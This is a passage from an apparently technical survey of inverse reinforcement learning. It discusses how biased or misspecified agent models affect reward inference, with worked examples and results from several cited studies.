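The method that best predicted the perfect planner's moves recovered almost none of its reward, while the method that predicted them worst recovered nearly all of it. Even a good method can mispredict moves, because many squares have several equally good ones. But an investigator who chose a method by its predictions would have chosen the worst one for inferring rewards, as in the 99-day example.

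The program that learned both the planner and the rewards from scratch scored the same 2.6% for all 12 agents. This suggests that its planner had learned to predict moves while making little use of the rewards, although the repeated figure could also be a mistake in the table. Starting from a perfect planner raised the average to 86%, so most of that score came from assuming that agents are roughly rational. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

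Shah and colleagues conclude that a neural planner's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning an agent's biases. Their figures support this for agents without softmax noise, where the exact calculation collected between 88% and 99% of the reward. For agents with the noise, it collected between 9% and 92%, and learning from known rewards did better for five of the six.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner. They train one network to summarize a set of trajectories and another to predict the reward of any state from that summary. This also requires examples with known rewards. They report near-ceiling results on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. On simulated robot tasks, they report that the method inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor the demonstrations were.

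They also prove that with enough data the method approaches the best possible inference, provided that the people it is applied to behave like those in the training examples. Outside a simulation, that condition would be difficult to check because nobody knows the true rewards. If researchers got the rewards by asking or watching people, any mistake about those people's preferences would be built into the training data.

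### When a bias helps the observer

Softmax errors reveal how much an agent cares, and other biases can also be informative if the resulting mistakes depend on what the agent wants. A perfect planner's preferences may therefore not be the easiest to infer.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver in traffic. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two cars however much she values speed. If she plans only three steps ahead, she merges when speed matters little to her, but leaves the road to overtake when it matters a lot. The observer considered four possible reward functions and knew how far ahead the driver planned. He typically gave the true reward function a probability of 0.25 for the far-sighted driver, no better than a guess, and 0.50 for the short-sighted one.

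Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. They altered one part of the expected utility calculation at a time, such as how the agent discounts or how likely it thinks good outcomes are. For seven of the eight, the observer learned more from the biased agent than from a perfect planner when the bias was set to its most helpful strength. Many other strengths made the inference worse.

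These benefits depend on the observer having the right model of the agent. When the observer wrongly assumed softmax errors, his inferences could be worse than if he had ignored the behaviour and kept his prior. For example, if a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby, he would conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as a larger one that the agent didn't see.

In simulations by Chan and colleagues, the observer's model of the agent didn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed softmax errors. An observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness also did better. They used simulations because they had no way of knowing real people's reward functions.

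### Small errors in the worst case

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic about models that are nearly right. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the two functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same and 1 if they are opposite, and unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, the reward function she infers can be about as far from the truth as an unrelated one.

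The discount factor has this effect because of potential shaping. Suppose the walker's γ is 0.9, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. The observer might infer that the walker gains 910 by reaching a certain corner and loses 1,000 one step later. With a γ of 0.91, the later loss counts as 910, so it cancels the gain and this explanation fits the walker's behaviour perfectly. With the true γ, the loss counts as only 900, so the corner is worth 10, as much as the cafe. The error grows without limit as the potential grows.

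Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. A walker turns left 50.5% of the time when left is better by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time when it is worse by 0.02. An observer whose estimate of this frequency is off by one percentage point could get the direction of the preference wrong.

The noise setting, α, is an exception. An observer who assumes the wrong positive α for a softmax agent gets the scale of the utilities wrong but ranks every policy correctly.

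These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions counts against a model. Few observers would seriously consider a reward of 910 for reaching a street corner. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward is still among them. This may explain why Chan and colleagues, whose observer chose from a short list of rewards, found that nearly correct models often worked well.

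*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result for a narrower kind of error, in which the person plans as the observer thinks, but for a reward function slightly different from the true one. The inferred rewards then work about as well in new environments as the person's own behaviour. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about a task, or noisier than the observer assumes. It covers a procrastinator only if she behaves in every environment like someone planning well for the same slightly different reward function.

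### What the observer can do

An observer can keep several models of the agent and use Bayes' rule to weight them, as the textbook's observer did by allowing for both discounting and noise in someone who put off a task. She can then check whether her conclusion depends on the model, and she has less reason to worry about which model is right if every plausible one gives the same preference.

The observer should allow for people who are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including those that infer a person's mistakes, assume that the person's policy stays fixed. A newcomer's route to the cafe may change every day for a week while her tastes stay the same.

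In the 99-day example, an observer who keeps several models can still favour the wrong one after applying Bayes' rule. She can do better by finding a situation where the models predict different choices. Suppose she has watched 199 days of work and one day at the goal, and favours the enjoyment model by 39 to 1. She then offers the person a shortcut to another goal that takes as much work. If the models have the same error rates as before, accepting is 95 times as probable under the goal model, so a single acceptance changes the odds to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of that model.

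*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that an observer who can't fully identify an agent's rewards can still infer rewards that will work in new environments, if actions lead to sufficiently different places across the environments observed. The contrary walker would still pass every test that only varies the environment, so the observer also needs another kind of evidence.

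The observer could ask the agent for more evidence. The robots in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) request further demonstrations that focus on features the person may have neglected the first time. They treat the new demonstrations as reliable about those features and less reliable about the rest. If they used a single noise setting for all the demonstrations, they would treat neglect of a feature as evidence that the person doesn't care about it.

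The observer can treat a statement as one more noisy choice. Suppose 80% of people who dislike a task say they dislike it when asked, and 10% of people who enjoy it say the same. If the worker says she dislikes her task, the odds in favour of the goal rise from 2.5:1 to about 20:1. But the observer has to estimate those two percentages from people whose feelings about their work are already known.
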